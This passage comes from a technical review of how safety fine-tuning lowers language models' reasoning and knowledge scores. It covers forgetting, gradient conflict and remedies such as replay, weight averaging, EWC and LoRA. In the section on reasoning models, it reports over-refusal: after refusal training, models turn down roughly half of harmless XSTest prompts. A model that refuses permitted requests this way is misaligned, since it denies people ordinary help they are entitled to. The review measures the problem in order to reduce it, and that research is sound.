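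Those averages cover slightly different tests, but the smaller model also lost more on the mathematics tests that both models took. Its score fell by 71 points on MATH500, against 18 for the larger model, and by 54 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, against 36. It lost less on GPQA, but only because it ended at 25.8%, about the level of random guessing.

The repeat study confirms that DirectRefusal does serious damage, but how much is much less certain. On GPQA, s1.1-32B ended at about 35% in both studies. On MATH500, it started at almost the same level in both, but fell to 48.8% in the original study and only to 74.4% in the repeat. Sampling noise on 500 questions can't explain a gap of 26 points. The cause might be the random seed used in training, the limit on answer length or the way the researchers scored the answers.

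The scoring is especially suspect. Xie and colleagues report a MATH500 score of 19.2% for the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, report 74.8% for the same model on MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 samples. A test procedure that misses so many correct answers from one model could also exaggerate the collapse of another. After training on the R1-ACT dataset, the smaller reasoning model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would earn about 10%. It was evidently failing to give usable answers to many questions, whether or not it had lost knowledge.

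Even so, safety data with written-out reasoning can still greatly reduce accuracy. The examples in R1-ACT contain reasoning about what the request involves, then whether it is harmful, and then how to respond. Training on them cut the smaller model's average accuracy to 21.1%, almost as low as training on DirectRefusal did. STAR-1, another dataset of this kind, cut it to 40.7%. These losses are much larger than those Huang and colleagues found with SafeChain, though the model here was smaller.

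The loss in reasoning also grew with the amount of safety data. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 300 and then 600, the smaller model's reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Yet just ten examples raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the full thousand raised it only to 99.5%. A developer who can accept a slightly less safe model may be able to avoid much of the loss in reasoning by using fewer examples.

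Using fewer examples didn't prevent over-refusal. Before safety training, the smaller model refused none of XSTest's safe prompts. It refused about half of them after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, and almost as many after training on just ten. After training on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests, it refused only 19%. It refused 56% after training on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests.

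### Chat models trained with DPO

All the 2025 and 2026 results so far come from supervised fine-tuning of reasoning models. Niu and colleagues instead used DPO to train two ordinary chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 27,000 pairs of answers with human safety labels. They measured the effect of this standard safety training as a baseline for their own method, which a later section covers. The last two rows of the table give the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, so lower is better.

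| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 62.55 | 81.65 | 80.67 |
| MMLU | 63.79 | 57.78 | 71.71 | 71.35 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 22.85 | 74.80 | 74.27 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 10.71 | 24.07 | 26.09 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 14.83 | 41.88 | 40.91 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.50 | 5.67 | 13.83 | 18.33 |

Llama lost 12.9 points on GSM8K, about seven standard errors. Qwen lost 1 point, which is within the noise. But the training hardly changed Qwen's behaviour. Its rate of harmful answers barely moved on SORRY-Bench and rose on HarmBench, so its small loss on GSM8K doesn't show that its abilities are more robust than Llama's.

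Another safety method in the same comparison, W-DOOR, did make Qwen safer. It cut harmful answers to 15.00% on SORRY-Bench and 0.51% on HarmBench, and improved Qwen's results on three of the other five safety tests. But Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 81.65% to 57.85%, and its MATH score halved. Llama lost only 4 points on GSM8K with the same method, though its safety on SORRY-Bench improved much less. How fragile a model looks therefore depends on how much the safety method changed its behaviour.

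Xie and colleagues report an even clearer case of a low tax that means nothing. They trained the smaller reasoning model on DirectRefusal with a form of LoRA and a lower learning rate. Its average reasoning accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 57.8% before training, but its scores on the three main safety tests were also unchanged.

A loss of capability doesn't guarantee a gain in safety. SafeRLHF lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 24 points and made the model less safe on all seven of Niu and colleagues' safety tests. By contrast, BFPO, which trains on a mixture of safety and general data, made Qwen safer on all seven. Qwen's GSM8K score rose by 2 points, and its largest loss on any capability test was about 1.5 points. The safety gains were modest on some tests, but this is evidence that a model can become safer with very little loss of capability.

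Some of the apparent safety tax may come from DPO itself. Niu and colleagues also trained Llama on the same collection of answers using people's rankings for helpfulness instead of the safety labels. This made the model much less safe, raising harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.50% to 57.32%. Its GSM8K score still fell to 59.97%, slightly below the 62.55% after safety training, so the safety run alone can't show that refusals caused the loss. MMLU fell about 3 points further with the safety labels than with the helpfulness rankings, so the choice of labels may also have had some effect.

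### Larger models and the leading laboratories

The 2025 and 2026 studies described here all used open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The largest models in the earlier studies, GPT-3 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, date from 2022 or before. None of these studies measured the tax on a current frontier model.

Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less. Bai and colleagues saw losses turn into gains as models grew, and warned that simply extrapolating from small models could be misleading. Xie and colleagues' two reasoning models fit the same pattern on mathematics. But Huang and colleagues found very large losses at 32 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent large losses when the training recipe is harsh.

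Leading developers may also use safety training that reduces capabilities less. DeepSeek's technical report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning in a separate stage, and they say their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

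A laboratory could measure the tax more directly by training one version of a model only to be helpful and another to be both helpful and harmless, then running both on the same capability tests. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of model and found the helpful-only version much easier to provoke into harmful answers, but their main capability results don't compare the two.

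## Whether the tax is a form of forgetting

A neural network that learns one task and then another often becomes much worse at the first. Researchers have known about this since the late 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting. As the toy model in the first section showed, a step that helps one task can move a parameter that another task depends on. Continual learning is the study of how to prevent this. Its main difficulty is the conflict between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (being able to learn new ones). Freezing every parameter would give perfect stability, but the network would learn nothing new.

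Safety fine-tuning looks like a case of forgetting, because a model that has learned mathematics does worse at it after learning to refuse. The diagnosis affects the choice of remedy. A developer who thinks fine-tuning is overwriting the model's algebra will try to protect the parameters involved, while one who thinks the model has learned to answer too briefly will change the safety data instead.

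### The argument from continual learning

Sun and colleagues argue for the diagnosis of forgetting in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Safety training is a later stage of training, with new data and often a new objective.
2. The gradients of the safety loss overlap with directions in parameter space that support general skills.
3. This overlap causes the loss of those skills.
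4. Removing the overlap from each safety update should therefore remove the loss.

Safety fine-tuning is an unusual case of continual learning because the training objective changes. In a standard experiment, a network might learn to classify one set of images and then another, with the same kind of loss throughout. A language model, by contrast, may go from predicting the next token to ranking one answer above another, as in DPO.

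Sun and colleagues have softened their claim about forgetting. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they wrote that the tax "primarily arises from" forgetting, and they called interference between gradients its root cause. In the May version, they describe forgetting as one important source among several. They also narrowed their claim of a theoretical guarantee that the method preserves general capabilities. The guarantee now covers only small steps and the reference data they chose.

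The May version leaves direct diagnostics of gradient conflict to future work. This is a large gap because the second and third steps are claims about gradients. The paper supports them mostly by showing that its remedy helps, but the remedy could help for other reasons, so the evidence can support only the weaker claim.

### Whether safety training comes later

Safety training came last in most of the experiments described so far, but the Olmo 3 recipe mixes safety examples with the other data. If the order of training causes the tax, the same safety examples should do less damage in a mixture than in a separate final stage.

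A controlled test of whether order matters would train two copies of a model on the same safety and general examples, with the examples mixed together for one copy and the safety examples last for the other. Sun and colleagues instead compared training on safety data alone with training on a mixture that added 10,000 general examples. After supervised fine-tuning on the mixture, the Qwen model did better on some capability tests and worse on others, and it was also less safe. Because the two datasets differed, this comparison can't isolate the effect of order.

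### Whether the gradients overlap

The toy model also shows what overlap means. Its safety gradient was (−4, −4), and its mathematics gradient was (2, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives their inner product, −8. Because it is negative, a small gradient-descent step on either loss will increase the other.

*SAVeR²* derives the general rule by comparing a training step on reasoning and safety data with the same step without its safety part. For small steps,

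reasoning lost in one step ≈ −learning rate × inner product of the safety and reasoning gradients

In the toy model, the learning rate was 0.1, so the rule predicts that the mathematics loss will rise by 0.8. The actual rise was 0.96. The other 0.16 came from the curvature of the loss, which the rule leaves out. When the inner product is zero or positive, the safety part of a small step does not harm reasoning.

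Researchers could test for the overlap in a real model by measuring these inner products throughout safety training and checking whether they are mostly negative. They often report the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths and ranges from −1 to 1. In the toy model it is −0.71. In a model with billions of parameters, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine can be tiny even when the gradients are related.

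*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares training gradients with the direction from an aligned model back to its pre-trained version. The cosine over all parameters was about 0.006 even where there was a significant correlation. In one layer of a small Qwen model, the cosine rose from 0.029 to 0.119 when only the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most were included. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't rule out harmful overlap, especially since small conflicts can add up over hundreds of steps.

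Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared the results of whole training runs instead of single gradients. For each of five open models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found the main directions in which safety tuning, training on mathematics problems and training on harmful answers had changed the weights. They scored the overlap between each pair of changes from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict. In the safety-tuned models, the changes from mathematics training overlapped with those from safety tuning more than the changes from training on harmful answers did.

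This is good evidence that learning mathematics and learning safety change many of the same directions. But the overlap score ignores sign, so it can't distinguish updates that oppose each other from updates that push the same way and would help each other. Ponkshe and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of learning conflict.

### Whether the overlap causes the loss

A causal test has to change only the overlap. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*. They studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between positions in a text. For each head, they measured how strongly the gradient from 500 harmful prompts opposed the gradient from 500 MMLU questions. They also switched each head off to see how much the model's knowledge and refusals depended on it. They then multiplied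 the opposition by a measure of the head's importance to get a conflict score.

Cai and colleagues then trained only a quarter of the heads on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. They chose the quarter with the highest conflict scores, the quarter with the lowest, or a random quarter. Each cell below gives average capability, then average safety, in percentages.

| Model | Before training | Highest-conflict heads | Random heads | Lowest-conflict heads |
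|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.1 / 67.2 | 56.0 / 91.8 | 57.8 / 94.4 | 61.3 / 92.6 |
| Qwen | 76.9 / 57.3 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 |
| Mistral | 35.5 / 50.1 | 19.3 / 70.2 | 30.9 / 66.1 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

For Qwen, the choice of heads changed capability by more than 18 points, and the version that kept more capability was also safer. The gap was widest on GSM8K, where the model scored 83.8% after training on the lowest-conflict heads and 36.2% after training on the highest-conflict ones, even though Cai and colleagues had picked the heads using MMLU questions, not GSM8K problems. How much capability the model loses depends on which part of it the safety training changes.

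It is less clear that opposed gradients are the reason. The conflict score also depends on how important each head is to the model, and changing an important head might do damage whether or not the gradients conflict. Cai and colleagues consider opposed gradients insufficient to predict harm. A better experiment would compare heads that matter equally to general skills but differ in how strongly their gradients conflict. Cai and colleagues also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between a group's conflict score and the capability lost per point of safety gained. If each correlation rests on only four groups of heads, as the experimental design suggests, a correlation of 0.73 could easily arise by chance.

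Gradient projection, explained in a later section, gives another kind of evidence. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO, its SimpleQA score fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. The score was 3.4% when they removed the gradients' overlap with general-skill directions and re-estimated those directions every five steps. It fell to 1.5% when they estimated the directions only once, so removing just any few directions evidently isn't enough.

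However, removing the overlap didn't remove every loss. Supervised safety training lowered the same model's score on AdvGLUE, a test with tampered inputs, from 77.6% to 69.5%. The score was 69.7% when training used projection and 75.4% when it mixed in general data. The protected directions may not have covered that ability, or the loss may have had another cause. Either way, the fourth step of the argument holds only for abilities that the reference set represents, and only for the part of their loss that comes from overlap.

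### Lost ability and suppressed ability

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that knowledge can remain in a model that appears to have forgotten it. They trained a new model on the birthdays, universities and other details of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

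To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. This retraining couldn't have taught the model the birthdays of people it left out, yet accuracy on those people was 96% at the end of the second task. The model had kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the questions. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) describes the internal representations in such a model as intact, but the link between them and its output as disrupted.

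Suppression is compatible with gradient conflict. Zheng and colleagues found that the old and new tasks pulled the parameters in opposite directions at the start of the second task, just as accuracy on the old task collapsed. The conflict may therefore cause the broken link. But a broken link would contradict the February claim that safety updates overwrite a model's earlier abilities. It would also make the tax much easier to repair.

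*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking whether careful prompting or a few worked examples bring the skill back. If they do, the model still has it. Confusingly, the guide calls only recoverable loss "alignment tax" and permanent loss "catastrophic forgetting", so by definition the tax could never be forgetting. It also treats the fine-tuned model's complete failure on a task the original model can do as a sign of forgetting, but a suppressed skill would produce the same result.

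Worked examples are more informative, but they often help undamaged models too. As a control, the researcher should give the same examples to the model from before safety training and see whether the gap between the two closes. Retraining is a stronger test for facts than for skills, because a model retrained on half of a set of algebra problems might learn algebra afresh and then solve the other half. The researcher would have to show that the model relearns algebra much faster than a comparable model that never had the skill.

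Suppression probably explains much of the worst losses. Ten minutes of training on 1,000 short refusals is unlikely to have erased the mathematical knowledge of Huang and colleagues' reasoning model. But *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that although studies of selected models fit the idea that post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge, they don't establish that it leaves the mechanisms behind reasoning unchanged.

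### Copying the format of refusals

A model might lose accuracy because it has learned to reason briefly. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data, even when answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. The coding losses that Jiang and colleagues measured after training on GPT-3.5's answers also fit this explanation, because those answers contained no long reasoning.

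Format can't explain all of the damage, because R1-ACT, whose examples contain structured reasoning, was almost as damaging as DirectRefusal. To measure the contribution of format, a researcher can compare how long the model reasons about mathematics problems before and after safety training. If the reasoning has become shorter, the researcher can block the marker that ends it and make the model continue for its original length. If accuracy returns, the model was stopping too early.

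Another useful control would be to train the original model on 1,000 harmless questions, each with one sentence of reasoning and a correct answer. If this hurt mathematical performance as much as DirectRefusal did, the refusals themselves would not be the problem.

### Safety data unlike the model's own writing

People or other models usually write the safety examples, and the model in training might never have produced such text itself. In a related explanation, Xie and colleagues conjecture that this mismatch damages reasoning.

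The mismatch could plausibly make each update larger. During supervised fine-tuning, the error on a token is roughly one minus the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.9 produces an error of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 produces an error of 0.99. Unfamiliar text contains more of these improbable tokens, so it changes the parameters more. On this view, familiar data would reduce forgetting by making the updates smaller, so the two explanations are compatible.

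The remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rewrite its own safety data. Xie and colleagues asked the model to restate each example's reasoning in its own words, and then its answer. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, they kept the original text. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the result, with the same settings as before. Its average reasoning accuracy before safety training was 57.8%.

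| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, with little or no reduction in safety. It recovered only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1, although other models had written those examples too. For the 32-billion-parameter model and DirectRefusal, average accuracy was 68.4% before safety training, 47.0% after safety training without rewriting, and 60.1% with rewriting. Rewriting lowered the safety average from 97.0% to 93.9%.

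The best result came from combining rewritten data with a low-memory form of LoRA. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting point. As mentioned earlier, the same training on the original data left the safety scores unchanged. Two of the four reasoning scores from that run were also identical to those of the model before this training, so something may have gone wrong with the run, but the result with rewritten data is impressive even without the comparison.

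Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. In their other experiment, what appears to be the same training on 600 original examples gave 16.4%, so the individual figures are not precise, but the effect of rewriting is much larger than this discrepancy.

The experiments show that rewriting the examples helps, but they are weaker evidence that it helps by reducing the mismatch with the model's own writing. Xie and colleagues measured the shift by comparing the model's answers to MATH500 before and after safety training, and found that accuracy was lower when the answers were less similar. This is close to circular, because a model that starts answering mathematics problems badly will produce dissimilar answers whatever the cause. Rewriting can also change the length and variety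 of the examples, so the format explanation could account for the benefit too.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by having a different model rewrite the same data under the same instructions, with the lengths matched. If only the target model's own rewrites protected reasoning, familiarity would be the likely cause. Researchers could also calculate the probability the original model assigns to each safety dataset before any training, and check whether it predicts the damage.

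### A real conflict of aims

Some requests are both useful and dangerous to answer. A security engineer may need to know how a piece of malware spreads, and so may an attacker. If developers want the model to refuse this question but a benchmark gives credit for answering it, no improvement in training can meet both goals. The model may know the answer and still lose the point because it refuses, as the developers intended.

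This kind of loss should appear only on requests that the safety policy covers. Researchers could test this by sorting benchmark questions by whether the policy would ever call for a refusal, then measuring the loss in each group. The loss on questions the policy covers should also persist when the model is trained on a mixture of safety and general data. A drop in scores on school-level word problems needs another explanation, since no sensible policy would forbid answering them.

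### Where the comparison with continual learning is weak

Much of continual learning deals with situations where the old data are gone or too expensive to store. But language model developers may still have their pre-training data, and outsiders who fine-tune an open model can usually find public instruction data that cover similar skills. Both can therefore often prevent forgetting simply by continuing to train on the old skills.

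General ability is also a collection of separate abilities, so a researcher who wants to protect it has to choose which ones to protect. Sun and colleagues tested this by using different reference data to protect Qwen during DPO. With helpfulness data alone, the model scored 88.7% on HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, but only 1.9% on SimpleQA. With truthfulness data alone, it scored 3.2% on SimpleQA, but its HHH score was 87.5%, the same as without protection. With both kinds of data used as separate directions, it scored 90.7% on HHH and 3.4% on SimpleQA.

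The comparison with forgetting is also misleading when the loss is intended. Continual learning counts any fall in performance on an old task as a failure, but developers want a safety-trained model to stop giving bomb instructions. A method that preserved all of the model's earlier behaviour would defeat the purpose of safety training. Over-refusal also fits the comparison poorly, because the model has applied a new behaviour too widely rather than lost an old one.

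### Whether a trade-off is unavoidable

Trade-offs between safety and performance are common in engineering. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a simple control system, where guarding against the worst case worsens average performance. The paper also describes these trade-offs as poorly understood in language models. The analogy with control systems doesn't show that making a language model safe must make it bad at tasks such as algebra.

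Most of the theory concerns the reverse case, in which later fine-tuning erodes safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this erosion is inevitable under certain geometric conditions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains why a model that has lost its safe behavior relearns it faster than it first learned it.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, also start from an aligned model that somebody fine-tunes for a new capability, and the loss that mainly concerns them is the loss of safety. But one of their theorems limits how much capability the model gives up in return for staying safe. They consider a model trained on capability data and safety data together, with a number λ setting the weight of the safety data. The theorem is

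capability shortfall ≤ λ × sum over shared prompts of (prompt's share of the safety data × divergence between the two sets of answers)

Suppose one prompt about malware makes up 1% of the safety data and also appears in the capability data. In the safety data, the response to it is always the same refusal, which makes up only 1 in 1,000 of the responses to that prompt in the capability data. The KL divergence introduced earlier is then the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9, so this prompt adds 0.069λ to the limit. A prompt that appears in only one dataset adds nothing, so if the datasets share no prompts, the shortfall is zero.

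This result matches the distinction between forgetting and a real conflict of aims. Refusals and algebra use the same parameters but occur on different prompts, so in this theory neither has to get worse. Where the same prompt calls for two different answers, some loss may be unavoidable, but the theorem can't prove this because it gives only an upper limit on the loss.

However, the theorem depends on strong assumptions. It describes the best possible solution to the joint problem and assumes that the network can represent whatever answers the two datasets require. Ordinary safety fine-tuning has no capability data to balance against and stops after a few passes, long before it reaches that solution. The theorem can therefore show that the algebra loss is avoidable in principle, but not that a given training recipe avoids it.

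The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit the theory but test it only loosely. They used Orca, a set of general instructions, in place of safety data, so they didn't measure refusals. The capability shortfall was smallest for a coding dataset, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts are similar. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the parameters close to those of the aligned model instead of training on both kinds of data. This preserved alignment well but left the model less able to learn the new capability.

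## Remedies without projection: mixed data, penalties, averaging and small updates

A developer can reduce the alignment tax without working out which directions in parameter space to protect. The options are to mix general examples into the safety data, penalise change from the original model, average the old and new weights, or restrict training to a few directions. Each option can also weaken the safety training, so each needs testing at several strengths.

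### Replay

Replay mixes general-purpose examples into the safety training data, so that damage to general skills raises the loss and later updates can repair it. Ouyang and colleagues did this during RLHF by adding pre-training text to the objective. Training maximises the average of

reward − β × log(*p*<sub>new</sub> / *p*<sub>old</sub>) + γ × log-probability of pre-training text

Here *p*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, and *p*<sub>old</sub> is the probability that the SFT model gives to the same answer. The β term is the KL penalty, and γ sets the strength of replay. As described earlier, replaying pre-training text restored one reading score but did little for another. It had little effect on helpfulness, since contractors liked the model's answers about as much with replay as without it.

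Safety fine-tuning now usually mixes in instruction data instead, and the main setting is the ratio of general to safety examples. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. Full fine-tuning on these alone cut the MMLU score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 54.5% to 9.3%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model was mostly failing to choose one. Adding 12,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, raised the score to 63.4%, which is higher than before fine-tuning. The mixture probably taught the model the answer format as well as repairing damage, because Sun and colleagues measured 71.1% for the same model before any extra training.

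Replay helped much less with mathematics. The MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 71.2% to 60.4% after training on safety data alone and to 61.4% after training on the mixture. Replay also made the safety training less effective. Before training, Qwen gave unsafe answers to 40.1% of the jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak test. This fell to 0.1% with safety data alone, but only to 16.3% with the mixture.

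Mou and colleagues mixed between one and five general examples with each safety example, and found that more general data preserved more capability but made the model less safe. Among the general datasets, OpenOrca preserved the most capability, while LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples, produced the safest model. But the team used 10,000 examples from OpenOrca and only about 1,000 from LIMA, so the amount of data could explain the difference.

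Replay can protect only the skills its examples cover. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues tested replay on OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pre-training data are public. They replayed up to four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data, which was 400 million tokens, or about 0.03% of the original 1.2 trillion. Replay gave a better trade-off than weight averaging on reading comprehension, but a worse trade-off on common-sense questions and translation.

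The extra examples also lengthen training. When Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to 10,000 safety examples, supervised fine-tuning took 4 hours 5 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes. Qwen's SimpleQA score recovered completely, from 0.8% to 3.5%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, dropped from 57.3% to 53.4%. A developer who uses replay should therefore choose examples for each skill that matters and test those skills separately.

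### Penalising changes in outputs

The KL penalty is the β term in the objective above. Suppose the SFT model gives a refusal a probability of 1%, and training raises it to 90%. The natural log of the ratio is about 4.5, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.45 from the reward for that answer. A larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour.

This example also shows that the penalty discourages the refusals developers want along with the side effects. The penalty acts directly only on the training prompts, so if those are all harmful requests, it doesn't directly limit changes in how the model answers algebra questions. Adding ordinary prompts would help, though that is partly a form of replay.

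Lin and colleagues tried KL penalties with β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but weight averaging kept more capability at the same reward. DPO has a similar limit because its formula is derived from the same reward objective with a KL penalty. Even so, the IFEval score of Sun and colleagues' Llama model fell from 67.3% to 41.2% under DPO. One reinforcement learning method, covered later, replaces the KL penalty with a null-space constraint.

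### Penalising changes in important parameters

A developer can also penalise movement of the parameters themselves. The simplest version adds the squared distance from the old parameters to the loss, which treats every parameter as equally important. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, gives each parameter its own weight:

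loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × sum over parameters of *F* × (new value − old value)²

The penalty pulls each parameter back toward its old value, more strongly the further it has moved. *F* sets the strength of the pull on each parameter, and λ scales the whole penalty.

*F* is the parameter's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to a change in that parameter. To estimate it, a researcher computes the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer for each of many old examples, squares each entry, and averages the squares. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes this as the usual shortcut, which keeps one importance value per parameter and ignores how parameters interact. Squaring matters because a well-trained model's gradients on different examples largely cancel, so a plain average would make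 important parameters look unimportant. The estimate may not need much data. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 samples were enough for small image classifiers, though a language model may need more because it has far more skills to cover.

The toy model from the first section shows the benefit of weighting each parameter separately. Its safety loss was (*a* + *b* − 4)², its mathematics loss was *a*², and both parameters started at 1. The mathematics gradient there is (2, 0), so *F* is 4 for *a* and 0 for *b*. EWC therefore holds *a* at 1 and lets *b* rise to 3, which removes the whole safety loss and leaves the mathematics loss at 1. If *F* were 1 for both parameters and λ were 4, both would settle at 1.5, leaving a safety loss of 1 and raising the mathematics loss to 2.25.

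Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast in a network that learned several versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. An equal penalty on all parameters left the network too little freedom to learn new versions, whereas EWC let it learn them and remember the old ones. They also trained agents on ten Atari games. Without EWC, an agent's combined score across the ten games stayed below a human's score on a single game, while agents with EWC learned to play several.

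These networks were tiny by current standards, and Lin and colleagues tested equal penalties on their language model but did not test EWC. Parameters also interact, so two changes that look harmless separately may do damage together. EWC measures each parameter's importance only once, at the start, but that importance can shift during training. EWC also takes a lot of memory because it stores an old value and an importance for every parameter, which adds 14 billion numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model.

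### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging happens after safety training and needs no further updates. For each parameter, the developer computes

averaged value = (1 − α) × value before training + α × value after training

An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the trained one. Unlike the λ method described earlier, which combines the outputs of two models, averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original.

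Lin and colleagues tested averaging most thoroughly. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, mainly by sampling 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. They then compared averaging with early stopping, two penalties on parameter changes that weight every parameter equally, LoRA, a penalty on changed outputs, and a moving average taken during training. Every method reduced the tax but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

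The effect of averaging varied by layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, the reward and the scores on language tasks both improved. They suggest that early layers compute features useful for many tasks, such as good representations of words, and that two models often rely on different features. Averaging pools these features, which makes it less likely that everything a task depends on fails at once. Their mathematical support for this explanation comes from analyzing a much simpler classifier.

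Heterogeneous model averaging applies this finding by dividing the layers into three groups, each with its own α. It keeps the average of the three values fixed and searches for the combination that best reproduces the fully trained model's answers. This improved on ordinary averaging. Using six or nine groups raised the reward but hurt reading comprehension, probably because the extra α values overfitted the reward.

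They also applied the method to two finished 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with DPO. For Zephyr-7B-β, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. The second model's win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. Some of these small gains may be noise. The win rate measures helpfulness, so it can't show whether the models still refused harmful requests.

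Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2 and report that it reduces the tax without lowering alignment performance. By their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the change made by training, and it would be risky to assume that this is enough for a refusal update.

Later results on safety data look more like a plain trade. Sun and colleagues averaged the Qwen model from before safety training with the one from after supervised fine-tuning:

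| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | SimpleQA | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.3 | 3.3 | 44.8 |
| After safety training | 57.3 | 0.8 | 90.5 |
| Averaged | 61.7 | 2.2 | 66.7 |

Averaging recovered about 60% of each capability loss but lost about half of the gain in jailbreak resistance. Llama's results were similar. Sun and colleagues report only one averaged model per training run, so a different α might have given a better balance between capability and jailbreak resistance.

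### Restricting the update with LoRA

LoRA adds its low-rank correction to the frozen weights:

new weights = old weights + (scale / *r*) × *B* × *A*

The rank *r* is the number of columns in the thin matrix *B* and rows in the thin matrix *A*. It limits the number of independent directions in the correction.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) makes the strongest case for LoRA as a remedy. Earlier research had found that a few directions in a model's activations or weights largely control refusal. Yet full fine-tuning on refusals changed most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that the unnecessary changes caused the damage to reasoning.

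They tested three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one on Llama (8 billion). They trained each on DirectRefusal, the dataset of short refusals that did so much damage in earlier experiments, using either full fine-tuning for 5 epochs (passes through the data) or rank-1 LoRA for 10. They applied LoRA only to the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. The safety tests were StrongReject and BeaverTails, and the reasoning tests were AIME24, GPQA and the programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP.

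LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding and the Llama model got slightly worse on AIME24, while the smallest model improved across the reasoning tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman averaged scores over eight answers per question, which makes these results steadier than most.

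They also changed a programming test that had started every answer with an introduction to finished code. That introduction forced reasoning models to skip their reasoning and made models write code when they would otherwise have refused. They suspect that the introduction explains the strangely low coding scores of untrained reasoning models in the SafeChain paper.

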